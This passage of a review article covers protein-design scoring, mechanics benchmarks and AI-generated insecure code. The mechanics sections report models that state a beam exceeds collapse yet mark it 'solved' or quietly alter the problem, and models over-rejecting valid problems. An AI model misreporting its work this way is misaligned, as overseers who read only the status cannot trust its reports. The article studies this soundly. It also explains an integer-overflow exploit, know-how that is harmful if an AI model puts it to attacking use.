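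The predictors also give high scores to different designs. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a large set of designs that a laboratory had tested without first filtering them through AlphaFold. The top 1 per cent by each predictor's score contained largely different binders, and few binders were in the top 1 per cent for every predictor. This suggests that the predictors' errors are partly independent, which is encouraging for ensembles. But a designer who keeps only the designs that every predictor scores highly will throw away most of the proteins that work.

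### When the score has already chosen the designs

Shanehsazzadeh's main experiment comes closer to the selection effect. Two versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran whole design campaigns without human help on any design decision. They used public design programs, ranked candidates mainly by an ensemble of three structure predictors, and delivered 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 with usable results, 354 (27 per cent) bound. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10 to 15 per cent as typical.

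The ranking was informative, since 49 per cent of the top-ranked designs bound. But when Shanehsazzadeh re-scored the delivered designs with the three predictors used to select them, average precision was only 0.52, where chance would give 0.31. The same three predictors had reached 0.66 on the earlier collection, even though only about one in nine of those designs had bound. The two sets differ in other ways, but a drop is to be expected, because once every design in a batch has a high score, much of the remaining difference between scores is error. Seven other predictors, not used in the ranking, did slightly better on the delivered designs, at 0.57. Their independence from the selection may explain this, but so may their number, since an ensemble of seven has an advantage over one of three.

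Claude's ranking mostly followed the score but also took account of written criteria for interface quality and risk. It did about as well as the score alone. Shanehsazzadeh calls the ranking calibrated, but in the sense used here it shows discrimination, because a rank is not a stated probability that can be compared with a success rate.

The scores were worst at predicting complete failure, and could not have been used to identify beforehand the target that no design would bind. That target was maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein, for which all 90 designs failed. For another target 3 of 90 designs bound, and for a third 1 of 30. The median scores for these three targets were between 0.68 and 0.70. Designs against the growth factor VEGF-A had an only slightly higher median of 0.72, but 54 of those 90 bound.

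LoPrete and Jeremić (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, report a more extreme case. They wanted variants of a natural protein that bind the rare-earth metals terbium and dysprosium and distinguish between them. One set of 93 designs came from about 10,000 candidates filtered partly by structural confidence. A second set of 100 came from a model trained on their company's binding measurements of roughly 2,500 proteins. The first set had the highest average confidence on several scores, and 97 per cent of its proteins could be produced, but only 16.7 per cent of the designs they could score bound terbium. The second set had the lowest confidence, yet 83.3 per cent of its scored designs bound terbium.

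The difference between the two sets can't be attributed to selection alone, because different programs generated them and only one of the programs had learned from measurements of binding. It is fairer to compare binders with non-binders within each set. A composite confidence score separated them well in the second set, with an AUROC of 0.85, but hardly at all in the first, where the designs had already been filtered by that score.

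### Failures that lie outside the score

Better statistics would not fix all of this, because the score reflects a structure predictor's confidence in a shape and does not measure some of the ways a protein can fail. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* re-examined designs against the virus behind Covid-19 that had failed in the laboratory. AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence that each one would fold as intended, much as it did for a comparison group of proteins known to bind. As the paper's title indicates, the problem involved self-association, in which copies of a protein stick to one another. A prediction for a single copy cannot account for that, just as a chip surrogate trained at one temperature cannot account for heat. *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* found the same problem on a larger scale. Most of the failed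 designs it examined had failed because they did not stay as single molecules.

A structure predictor's confidence in the part of an antibody that binds the target may be a poor guide to whether the antibody will bind. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) analysed 2,464 antibody candidates and found that the confidence score separated binders from non-binders better when it left out the loops that normally bind the target.

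A predictor trained on the outcome in question does help. LoPrete and Jeremić's model predicts how strongly a given protein will bind a given metal under given assay conditions. Its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.92 in all three sets of designs they tested, and it ranked the binders it had helped to design in almost exactly the order of their measured binding strength. That ranking may be weaker evidence against the selection effect than it seems, because the search had mainly maximised the predicted difference between the two metals, not the strength of binding to either. LoPrete and Jeremić still limit the number of search rounds, because a search that goes on too long starts to find proteins that score well because of the predictor's errors.

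## Language models that calculate a structural limit and accept a design beyond it

A surrogate model trained at one temperature gives no warning about heat because it contains no information about it. Language models sometimes accept a design even when they have calculated that it exceeds a structural limit. In October 2026, two researchers at Santa Clara University published experiments in which a model calculated the load at which a steel beam collapses, wrote that the requested load was higher, and still reported the problem as solved.

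### Thirty problems and their impossible twins

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, gave 14 language models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The problems in each pair differ in a single number or assumption that makes one physically impossible, while the other is valid and has an answer. If a model misses the flaw, its answer to the valid version shows whether it could do the mechanics. The valid version also helps identify models that reject every problem.

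The problems were of five kinds, with six pairs of each. In the flawed versions, a two-span beam is loaded beyond collapse, a turbine disk spins faster than its burst speed, or the model is asked when a curved strip will snap through although the strip is too shallow to snap. In the other two kinds, a disk is said to be tight on its shaft after a spin test that would have loosened it, or a gauge reading contradicts how a beam lifts off the ground.

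Yang and Wang solved every problem with two independent numerical methods and kept it only if all the answers agreed to one part in a million. OpenSees, a program for simulating structures in earthquakes, confirmed every flaw in three of the five kinds of problem. For the other two, turbine disks and shaft fits, the only evidence is the agreement between the two numerical methods.

Each model received a prompt to act as an expert mechanical engineer, work without tools and end with a machine-readable block containing its numerical answers and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt contained no warning that a problem might be impossible. A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if it withheld a required answer. Rejecting a valid problem counted as a false alarm.

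### Stating the flaw and reporting "solved"

One pair concerns a 7.8-metre beam resting on ground that can push up on it but cannot pull it down. A heavy load near the right end makes the left end rise by 3.49 mm. The reading from a gauge at the left end matches this rise in the valid version, but in the flawed version it shows that the end has moved down by 2.84 mm.

OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, but then ignored it, worked out how the beam lifts and reported "solved". Two other Anthropic models accepted the reading. Sonnet 5 took it as confirmation that the left end had stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 based its whole answer on it.

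Fable 5.1's reply was typical of how recent models fail on flawed problems. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, all from Anthropic, answered 90 flawed problems between them and failed to reject 12. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 the model answered a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". Eight of these corrections disregarded the gauge, two replaced an impossible load with the largest load the beam could carry, and one assumed a loose fit where the problem specified a tight one. In the twelfth reply, Opus 5 calculated with the impossible load and returned a number that does not correspond to any possible state of the beam.

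Other language models sorted these replies into categories, and no human expert checked the sorting. But Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in the replies with the solutions to the corrected problems, and the comparison supports the count of 11.

For an engineer who reads the whole reply, a correction like Fable 5.1's may be more useful than a refusal, much like a colleague saying that the gauge must be wrong and giving the answer without it. But software that reads only the status receives numbers and no warning. In six of the 11 replies, the data block also had a "reason" field that mentioned the correction, but in the other five, only the surrounding prose mentioned it.

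Older models made less excusable mistakes. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, and in 5 of those 8 it still gave numbers for the impossible state. In 14 of its 30 flawed problems, Sonnet 5 made a check that should have revealed the flaw, then drew the wrong conclusion from it. Haiku 4.5 neither checked for the flaw nor mentioned it in 21 of its 30 flawed problems.

### Good solvers that reject little

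The models also attempted 25 separate valid problems of the same five kinds. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of them and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed problems. Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7 of the flawed problems.

The pairs allow a fairer comparison because they show how each model handled flawed problems whose valid versions it could solve. GPT-5.5 solved 18 valid versions and rejected 16 of the matching flawed ones. Opus 4.8 solved 25 and rejected only 5 of the matching flawed ones, so weak mechanics can't explain most of the flaws it missed. Across all 14 models, better solvers tended to reject more flaws, but the rank correlation of 0.70 still allows large exceptions.

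A high rejection count can also be misleading. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, and each time its only reason was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models rejected flawed problems 279 times, and in 275 of those rejections they named the flaw that Yang and Wang had planted.

Opus 4.8 was much better at finding errors when its task was to review. In a separate test, it found all 21 errors planted in worked solutions and raised no false alarms on the 21 correct versions. On 20 simpler problems with a flawed premise, it rejected only 6 when the prompt gave no warning, and 17 when the prompt told it to check the problem and offered "flawed" as a status. The results for solutions and premises are not directly comparable, because a wrong step in a solution differs from a wrong premise in a question, but the 6 and the 17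 come from the same 20 problems. When models review program code, they also find flaws that they let through while writing it.

Rejection rates can also change from one day to the next. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a run that began about a day after the first collection. It still solved 28 valid versions, compared with 29 before. The prompts and the reported model name had not changed, and Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had altered the model behind the name or Opus 5 varies this much. The figure of 12 misses in 90 comes from the first three runs, while the later run had 18 misses in 30.

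### Measuring the distance past collapse

A model might accept an impossible beam because its calculation is too rough to show that the load exceeds the limit. Yang and Wang (2026) tested 12 models for this in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*. They used two of the earlier kinds of problem, the two-span beam and the turbine disk, and set loads and speeds at known distances from the limit.

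When a steel beam bends far enough, the steel at the most heavily stressed point yields. That point then turns like a stiff hinge, and its resistance to bending stops increasing. The beam collapses once it has enough of these hinges to move freely. In one of the problems, a 340 kN load sits on a 4.5-metre span, 1.8 metres from one end. Hinges form at both ends of the span and under the load, and each resists with a moment of 213.4 kN·m.

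Suppose all the loads on the beam grow in proportion, by a load factor λ. If the loaded point sinks by a small distance δ, the load does work of 340λδ. The end hinges turn through angles of δ/1.8 and δ/2.7, and the hinge under the load turns through the sum of the two. At collapse, the work done by the load equals the work absorbed by the hinges:

340 λ δ = 2 × 213.4 × (δ/1.8 + δ/2.7)

The δ cancels, giving λ = 1.162, so the beam cannot reach the load factor of 1.511 that the problem asks about. Opus 5 did this calculation and wrote that 1.511 "cannot be reached", but still reported "solved".

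To compare problems, call the calculated limit *c* and the load factor or speed in the problem *d*. The margin is

m = d/c − 1

A problem is valid if its margin is negative and impossible if it is positive. Another beam had a limit of 1.701 and a stated load factor of 2.211, so its margin is 2.211/1.701 − 1, or about 0.30, which means that the stated load is about 30 per cent above the beam's collapse load.

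Each beam problem has four questions. Three of them, such as where the first hinge forms, don't depend on the stated load, so they have answers even in the flawed version. The fourth is how much bending remains at the middle support after the beam is loaded to the stated factor and then unloaded. This question has no answer if the beam collapses before the load reaches that factor. For the beam with the limit of 1.701, Opus 5 wrote that 2.211 "exceeds the plastic collapse factor 1.701", gave the bending that would remain after loading to the point of collapse, and reported "solved".

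Yang and Wang also asked each model for only the limit in ten separate questions, five about beams and five about disks. Each question used a design from one of their problems, and an answer passed if its error was less than half the difference between the correct limit and the load or speed in that problem.

| Model | Limit questions passed | Valid beams solved | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected |
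|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 9 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| Fable 5.1 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 10 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 |

Opus 5's error on the beam limits was at most about 0.014 per cent. It accepted a load 10 per cent past collapse, an excess roughly 700 times as large as that error, so imprecise calculation cannot explain the acceptance. The difficulty of calculating the limit doesn't explain the pattern of acceptances either. Yang and Wang chose beams because they expected models to calculate the beam limit more precisely than the disk limit, yet the last three models in the table accepted impossible beams more often than impossible disks.

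The limit questions used other designs, so they don't show what a model calculated in a particular reply, but the replies themselves give some indication. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together accepted 74 impossible beams and disks. In 27 of these replies, all from the two Opus models, the model stated the violation or gave a limit below the requested value. Another 29 replies gave answers that fit an altered problem, usually one with a stronger beam. The remaining 18 contained no sign that the model had checked the limit.

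### One beam, two questions

Yang and Wang then made 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of them impossible, and gave each design to a model with several different prompts. Some prompts asked for the full set of answers, as before. Another asked only whether the beam could carry the stated load without collapsing, or whether the disk could reach its stated speed without bursting.

When asked only whether a design was feasible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the valid ones. When it had to give full answers and a single status, it accepted 21 of those 40. Gemini 3.8 Flash received only the beams. When asked only about feasibility, it rejected all 20 impossible beams and none of the valid ones. When it had to give full answers, it accepted 6 of those 20 and gave no answer for another 6.

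Since the designs were the same, both models were able to judge them. Each used its knowledge of the limit to answer one question but failed to use it, or to act on it, when answering another. On the four grades of failure knowledge, both models could answer correctly when asked, but neither reliably acted on the flaw.

The replies suggest that Opus 5 and Gemini fell short at different points. In 10 of its 21 acceptances, Opus 5 stated that the load or speed was beyond the limit, and in 5 more it printed a limit below the load or speed without comparing the two. In at least the first 10, Opus 5 had recognized the flaw but gave a status that didn't reflect it. Gemini never printed the limit when it accepted a design. It may not have compared the load with the limit until a question directed it to, as the feasibility question does, just as a question about a radiator draws attention to heat.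 This reading of Gemini is less certain, because a model can calculate something and leave it out of its visible reply.

The narrower question reduced the opposite error in a third model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, which rejected 10 to 13 of 20 valid disks whenever it had to give full answers. When asked only about feasibility, it rejected none of the valid disks and 14 of the 20 impossible ones.

In another experiment on the original problems, Opus 5 could write and run Python code but still accepted 28 of 38 impossible designs. In 22 of those 28 cases, its code had printed a limit below the requested load or speed. Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved similarly when Yang and Wang also asked it for the collapse limit of the original beams. It accepted nine impossible beams, and in six of those replies it reported a limit lower than the load it had accepted.

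When the prompt gave the correct limit and said whether the load or speed was above or below it, the three models rejected 159 of 160 impossible cases across the two answer formats. But a model could have succeeded by following the word "above" or "below" without using any mechanics, so this result is little evidence that the models know how a design can fail.

### The status label and the rule for declining

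The models may have known that the fourth question had no answer but considered "solved" the better description of a reply with three correct answers out of four. The original prompt encouraged this reading to some extent. Its instructions were to report "cannot solve" if "you cannot give a valid answer", and in that case to withhold all four answers.

Yang and Wang tested two changes on the original 20 impossible beams. Under the original rule, Opus 5 rejected 3 of them. When the prompt told it to decline if "any requested quantity has no valid value", it rejected 10. When each of the four answers had its own status, it rejected 14. In all 14 replies, it declined only the impossible question and answered the other three correctly. None of the formats produced a false alarm.

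So the wording accounts for a good part of Opus 5's poor score on beams. Further tests gave evidence against the more specific idea that the model was protecting its valid answers. If that were right, Opus 5 should reject fewer impossible beams when it has more valid answers to lose. On a new set of beams 10 or 30 per cent past collapse, it rejected 14 of 20 when asked only the impossible question, and 18 of 20 when three valid questions came with it. It had no valid answers to protect when it accepted the other six beams in the first condition.

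The benefit of separate statuses also did not carry over to the 80 designs from the feasibility experiment. With separate statuses, Opus 5 rejected four more impossible beams than with a single status, but it rejected fewer disks, and total acceptances only fell from 21 to 20. A team that tested this format only on the original beams might have adopted it as a solution.

The choice of label had a larger effect in the earlier study. "Cannot solve" can mean that the problem is impossible or that the model is unable to solve it, so a model that has just solved a corrected version may avoid the phrase. Yang and Wang replaced it with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Rejections rose from 12 to all 30 for Opus 5 and from 9 to all 30 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses, so the change probably made it check more as well as report differently.

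But two models solved fewer valid problems under the new format. Opus 4.8 fell from 24 to 19, and Sonnet 5.5 from 29 to 25. Sonnet 5.5 had little to gain from the change, since it already rejected 27 flaws under the old format. The number of pairs in which it both solved the valid version and rejected the flawed one fell from 26 to 25. Opus 5 had no such drop and handled all 30 pairs correctly.

Penalties for wrong answers had mixed effects too. In the later study, one prompt offered a point for a correct answer, took away nine for a wrong one, and gave nothing for "cannot solve". If *p* is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score for answering is

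p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. Under this rule Opus 5 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 9, and Opus 4.8 also rejected all 18, up from 5. Neither raised a false alarm on the disks. Another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, became so cautious that it declined 16 of the 20 valid beams. The scoring rule pays for withholding an answer whether or not the model has found a flaw, so more rejections under it don't by themselves show better detection.

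### Whether the beams were really impossible

The two spans of each beam have different cross-sections, which meet at the middle support. The hinge there forms in the weaker section. Both of Yang and Wang's solvers assume this, but the original problems did not specify it. A model that used the stronger section would calculate a higher collapse load, and 14 of the 20 impossible beams would then count as possible. Agreement between the two solvers doesn't test the assumption, because they share it.

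The models did not consistently misread the problem, which weakens this objection. On the 19 valid beams where the two readings give different answers, Opus 5 always used the weaker section. It used the stronger section on 11 of the 19 impossible beams it accepted. It therefore seems to have known the standard rule and abandoned it when the rule made the problem unsolvable.

Six beams remain impossible on either reading, with loads 10 or 30 per cent above the collapse load. Opus 5 accepted five of these, and in all five replies it stated that the load was beyond the limit. Yang and Wang also reran the 20 impossible beams with a problem text that included the weaker-section rule and declared all the numbers exact. Opus 5 rejected five of them, compared with none under the original text in the same test. It accepted the other 15 and stated the violation in 13 of those replies.

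Rounding matters more for loads close to the limit. If a problem gives a span as 5.6 metres, the true length might be from 5.55 to 5.65. Yang and Wang set every input to the top or bottom of its rounding range and recalculated the limits. Every impossible beam in the main set with a margin of 3 per cent or less became possible for some combination of values. Those with a margin of 10 per cent or more stayed impossible in every combination they tried, although this check does not cover every value within the ranges.

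A model that accepts a load 0.3 per cent past collapse may therefore be allowing for rounding, as a sensible engineer might. Fable 5.1 seems to apply some such tolerance. In one set of beams, it accepted all six that were 0.03 per cent past the limit and rejected all six at 0.1 per cent. Allowing for rounding also weakens part of the feasibility experiment, because 10 of the 21 impossible designs that Opus 5 accepted in full answers were beams only 0.03 or 0.1 per cent past collapse. The data were given as exact, so those beams were impossible as written, but the difference would be negligible in practice. The acceptances at 10 and 30 per cent are much harder to justify.

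### Newer models and designs of their own

The newest models did far better. With the ordinary prompt and no warning, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each rejected all 70 impossible beams and disks and none of the 70 valid ones. GPT-6-Astra rejected 69 of the impossible designs. Some of these designs were only 0.01 per cent past the limit, the smallest margin in the study. For one such beam, Opus 5.5 calculated a limit of 1.68934 against a requested load factor of 1.68951. It explained that the fourth question had no valid answer and that the format allowed only one status, so it reported "cannot solve". Opus 5 had the same choice with a load 30 per cent past collapse and reported "solved".

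Another new model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, rejected all 18 impossible disks in the main set but only 3 of the 20 impossible beams. It accepted 2 of the other beams and gave no answer for 15, mostly because it ran out of time. Even Opus 5.5 missed 2 of the 20 simpler problems with flawed premises in Yang and Wang's earlier study. Still, by October 2026, the best models both calculated the limits for beams and disks of this kind and rejected designs beyond them.

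These experiments tested models on designs that someone else had specified. *Toward Engineering AGI*, by Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), came closer to real design work by having models produce their own controllers, circuits and structures for 101 tasks, then testing in simulators whether each design worked. The best model of that time passed about 34 per cent of its attempts. The models did not have to predict which of their designs would fail, so the results provide little evidence of what the models knew.

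The limits in Yang and Wang's problems were also textbook ones. Each problem specified the relevant load or speed, and standard theory gives a single number to compare it with. To reject such a problem, a model has to compare the two and act on the result. A model designing a shelf bracket from scratch would first have to think of checking for soft plaster or a radiator, with no formula in the request to suggest either.

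## Code whose security flaws its author finds only when asked

A model that writes software chooses the design itself, and the request seldom states the limits that the design has to respect. Testers can run the program on awkward inputs to see whether it fails, and they can also ask the model to review its own code. Models often find flaws in code they wrote moments before. The generation-review gap is the difference between the flaws a model puts into its work and the flaws it can find there on review.

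### A multiplication that wraps around

Suppose a program written in the programming language C has to read *n* whole numbers and keep them in memory. It first reserves the space. Each number usually takes 4 bytes, so the program requests 4*n* bytes, or 40 bytes for ten numbers.

If the computer stores sizes in 32 bits, the largest possible size is 2³² − 1, or 4,294,967,295. Anything larger wraps around past zero, like a car's mileage counter. Now let *n* be 2³⁰ + 1, which is 1,073,741,825:

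4*n* = 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4

The program reserves 4 bytes, enough for a single number, and then tries to store more than a billion. The rest overwrite other data in memory. An attacker who controls *n* can use this to crash the program and sometimes to take it over. One extra line that rejects any *n* greater than the largest size divided by 4 prevents this. A test with ten numbers or ten thousand will pass with or without that line, because the failure begins only at *n* = 2³⁰.

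Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found the unguarded multiplication in code from all seven models they tested. Each model received 500 requests for code in security-sensitive areas, such as memory handling and password storage. An analysis tool flagged 55.8 per cent of the 3,500 programs as vulnerable. The rate ranged from 48.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4 per cent for GPT-4o. For 1,055 findings, the tool used a solver to calculate an input that triggers the flaw, such as the *n* above. It based the other findings on suspicious patterns in the code.

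Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the tool, and the 55.8 per cent figure depends entirely on the tool's results. The models were mid-tier, chosen partly for cost. A solver's proof also holds only for the arithmetic it assumes, and this *n* would not wrap around on a computer that stores sizes in 64 bits. But when Blain and Noiseux built attacks for seven of the flaws, six worked, including four that caused memory errors.

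### Reviews with and without clean code

The review experiment used an earlier, smaller run of 50 requests and five models. Blain and Noiseux took 89 programs with a proven flaw, gave each back to the model that had written it, and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the 89 (79 per cent) as vulnerable. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o identified 12 of its 18.

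This looks like the second grade of failure knowledge, which is finding a flaw in an open review, although the word "security" narrows the search. But the models reviewed only flawed code, so their false-alarm rate is unknown.

The missing control matters because a model that flags most unsafe code may also flag most safe code. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, had models classify 400 unsafe and 400 safe pieces of code. GPT-5.5 flagged 365 of the unsafe pieces, a better detection rate than 79 per cent, but it also flagged 305 of the safe ones. Some of those alarms may have been right. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that, in files whose known flaw had already been fixed, an average of 25 per cent of alerts pointed to other genuine bugs. Even if a quarter of GPT-5.5's 305 alarms were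 correct, it would still have wrongly flagged more than half of the code labelled safe.

The wording of the request can also affect how many flaws a review reports. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked Claude Code to review nine short scripts and list no more than five problems in each. It listed 45, the maximum. Every script may have had at least five problems, but we can't tell without a clean script for comparison.

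Stronger models still miss flaws when they review. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) used 265 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. On the 260 pairs that both methods completed, Claude Opus 5.5 found 73.8 per cent of the target flaws by direct review and 81.5 per cent inside a program designed for security reviews. That program found six flaws that every direct reviewer had missed, but each was in a report of 14 to 32 findings that a developer would have had to sort through.

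### Working programs that fail a security test

Running a program against a security test avoids relying on a reviewer's opinion. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) contains 899 tasks with two sets of tests, one for whether the program does its job and one for whether it is secure. For 11 open-weight models, between 24 and 60 per cent of the programs that did their job failed a security test. The share was 6 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though these two were tested on only 80 tasks.

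Two coding agents (models that run tools in a loop) left 31 and 34 per cent of their working programs insecure. Both used small Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these results are little evidence about agents built on the best models.

Differences between tasks accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while differences between models accounted for only 6 per cent. Some tests were arguably unfair. In one category of flaw, 98 per cent of the tasks tested for a limit that the request never mentioned, so a model could fail by not guessing it.

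Models also repeated their flaws. For 86 per cent of the insecure working programs, every other program that the same model wrote for the same task at the same randomness setting was also insecure. That figure is less striking than it sounds, because there were only three samples per setting and so at most two other programs to compare. The repetition still defeats the common check of asking a model several times and distrusting answers that vary.

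### Why confident code reveals little about its flaws

Rahman and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty from the probability it assigned to each token it wrote. They averaged this uncertainty over each program and used it to rank insecure programs above secure ones, but the AUROC was only 0.61. Uncertainty was even less useful for finding the flawed line.

This is because routine code has a high probability whether or not it is safe, so the probability doesn't indicate safety. A model whose training data contains the unguarded multiplication thousands of times writes it as readily as a harmless loop.

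Rahman and colleagues prove that, over any stretch of code, the writer's choices can carry no more information about the program's security than the amount of uncertainty in those choices. A choice between two equally likely tokens can carry up to one bit, but at odds of 99 to 1 it can carry only about 0.08 bits on average. The limit applies to what the writer's choices add to the request and the code so far. A reader who understands overflow can still see what is wrong with the finished line.

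### Scoring one program under two reviews

Rahman and colleagues therefore measure how a model responds to the finished code under review. They call the result audit pressure, and calculate it as follows:

1. Remove the comments, because one that claims to prevent an attack might sway the reviewer.
2. Show a model the task and the program, and tell it to review the code for security as an attacker would, returning it unchanged if nothing needs fixing.
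3. Instead of letting the model write its reply, feed it the original program token by token and record the probability that it would have copied each one.
4. Do the same with an instruction to review for readability and style.
5. For each token, subtract the logarithm of the security reviewer's probability from that of the style reviewer's.
6. Add up the positive differences within each statement of the program.

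For token *t*, then,

audit pressure = log *p*(*t* | style review) − log *p*(*t* | security review)

A high value means the security reviewer would have written something else at that point, while the style reviewer would have been more willing to leave the code alone. Subtracting the style review removes changes that any reviewer might make, such as a better variable name.

One program in the study used the Python function `eval` to evaluate a formula typed by the user, but `eval` will run almost any code the user types. After the word `eval`, the style reviewer gave the program's next token a probability of 51 per cent. The security reviewer gave it less than 1 per cent and predicted a call to a safer function for reading the formula. The audit pressure on that token is therefore more than log(0.51/0.01), or about 3.9. The model that wrote the program was most uncertain at a different line,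 a list of forbidden words.

The method can also detect a missing check. In the memory example, a security reviewer would probably write the size check before the line that reserves the memory. Suppose it would copy the first token of that line with probability 0.2, and the style reviewer would copy it with probability 0.8. The pressure at that token is log 4, or about 1.4, so the line just after the missing check gets the score.

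The clearest evidence that models detect flaws better when reviewing code than when writing it comes from open-weight models' audits of their own code. In 3,910 insecure programs, ranking the statements by the model's hesitation while writing them put the flawed one first 6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than the 9 per cent expected from a random order. When the same models reviewed the programs and scored each statement, the flawed one ranked first 51 per cent of the time. A general tendency to raise alarms can't produce this result, because only one statement per program can rank first.

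Choosing between programs was harder. When a model had written both secure and insecure solutions to a task and then audited them, it picked a secure one 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a random pick. The smallest model did worse than chance, so not every model has security knowledge that a review can bring out. A single 32-billion-parameter model that audited all the models' code reached 74.3 per cent. Asking that auditor whether each program was vulnerable worked just as well (74.2 per cent), so the elaborate scoring adds nothing when choosing between programs, though it has the advantage of pointing to a specific line of code.

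### Mentioning security and delivering the flaw

Models that reason before answering can review their code before delivering it. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) searched the full reasoning of six open-weight models on 173 programming tasks for words beginning with "secur" or "vulnerab". In 11 of 12 comparisons, the reasoning behind secure programs contained such words at least as often as the reasoning behind insecure ones. But even when the words appeared, 5 to 61 per cent of the working programs were insecure, depending on the model and task set.

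In one case, a Qwen model had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Early in its reasoning, it noted that a prefix containing # or ? should be invalid, but the code it then drafted checked only for slashes and empty prefixes. It reread the draft, judged the checks sufficient and delivered the code unchanged. Because # ends the part of a web address that names the server, a user can enter a hostile site's domain followed by #, and the program will contact that site instead of the trusted one.

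Han and colleagues also gave two of the models tasks on which the models had previously written insecure code. This time they told the models that the code would run under strict security requirements, and that they should reread their drafts and fix any weakness. Most of the new programs were secure, but 187 working ones were not. In 72 per cent of those 187 runs, the model had identified the potential flaw while reasoning. Sometimes it left out the protection because it had not been requested, or because another part of the system should handle it. In other runs it fixed only part of the flaw, for example by blocking private network addresses but still following redirects.

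These runs resemble the mechanics problems in which a model stated that a beam would collapse and still reported "solved", except that here the model at least tried to repair the flaw, though it didn't finish. Reasoning also helps. Han and colleagues checked 70 alarms that their scanner had raised during the reasoning behind programs that ended up secure, and in 45 of them the draft really was vulnerable and the model later repaired it on its own.

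The paper's remedy checks the draft against a set of rules as the model writes it. When a rule matches, the system interrupts the model, names the flaw, quotes the code and suggests a fix. On the tasks that had gone wrong before, this raised the share of secure, working programs from 13 to 81 per cent for the Qwen model and from 7 to 88 per cent for Google's Gemma. These figures are close to a best case, because the rules came from the models' earlier answers to the same tasks. Rules made from half of the tasks caught only 7 per cent of the flaws in the other half.

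Without the suggested fix, the warnings achieved only 60 and 62 per cent. The general instruction to reread and fix the code had achieved about 62 and 59 per cent on the same tasks, so the repair advice seems to have made much of the difference.

### What happens when the request mentions security

The simplest explanation for the gap is that nobody asked for secure code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey, argues that models aim for code that runs and satisfies the literal request, while requests usually leave security unstated. If that were the whole story, asking for security should remove most of the flaws. Blain and Noiseux tried this on their smaller set of requests, Xu and colleagues on six commercial models, and *CIPHER* (2026) on cryptographic code from seven models. Their results disagree sharply:

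| Study | Insecure without a security request | Insecure with one |
|---|---|---|
| Blain and Noiseux | 64.8% | 60.8% |
| *CIPHER* | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | 78.2% | 15.7% |

The tasks explain part of the disagreement. Some of Xu and colleagues' tasks explicitly request an unsafe function, so a model that follows the instructions will fail, and a request for secure code gives it a reason not to use that function. The scoring was also less strict. A small classifier, trained on examples from the same collection, judged which programs were safe, and it matched human labels on only 84 per cent of 142 Python programs. When Xu and colleagues ran actual security tests on code from six open-weight models, asking for secure code helped less. With ten attempts per task, the models produced at least one secure, working program for 49.7 per cent of tasks without a security request and 61.9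 per cent with one.

In their security prompt, Blain and Noiseux specifically told the models to guard against integer overflow, but the rate of memory flaws hardly changed. A lack of security instructions therefore can't explain those flaws. The newer models that Xu and colleagues tested might have done better.

A hint about the particular task can work much better than a general request to write securely. Xu and colleagues had one model read only the task and name a few likely weaknesses from a public catalogue, then passed the catalogue's descriptions and advice to the model writing the code. Four open-weight models wrote safe code 91.2 per cent of the time with these hints, and 33.9 per cent when told only to write securely. When given just the names of the weaknesses, they reached 88.0 per cent. When given weaknesses picked at random from the catalogue, they reached 44.2 per cent even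 with the full descriptions and advice, so security vocabulary alone doesn't explain the gain.

When the same models had to audit and repair their own drafts, they reached only 54.9 per cent. They could often write a safe version once told what the danger was, but were worse at identifying the danger themselves. The same classifier judged all of these programs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the differences are large.

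### Training data and missing checks

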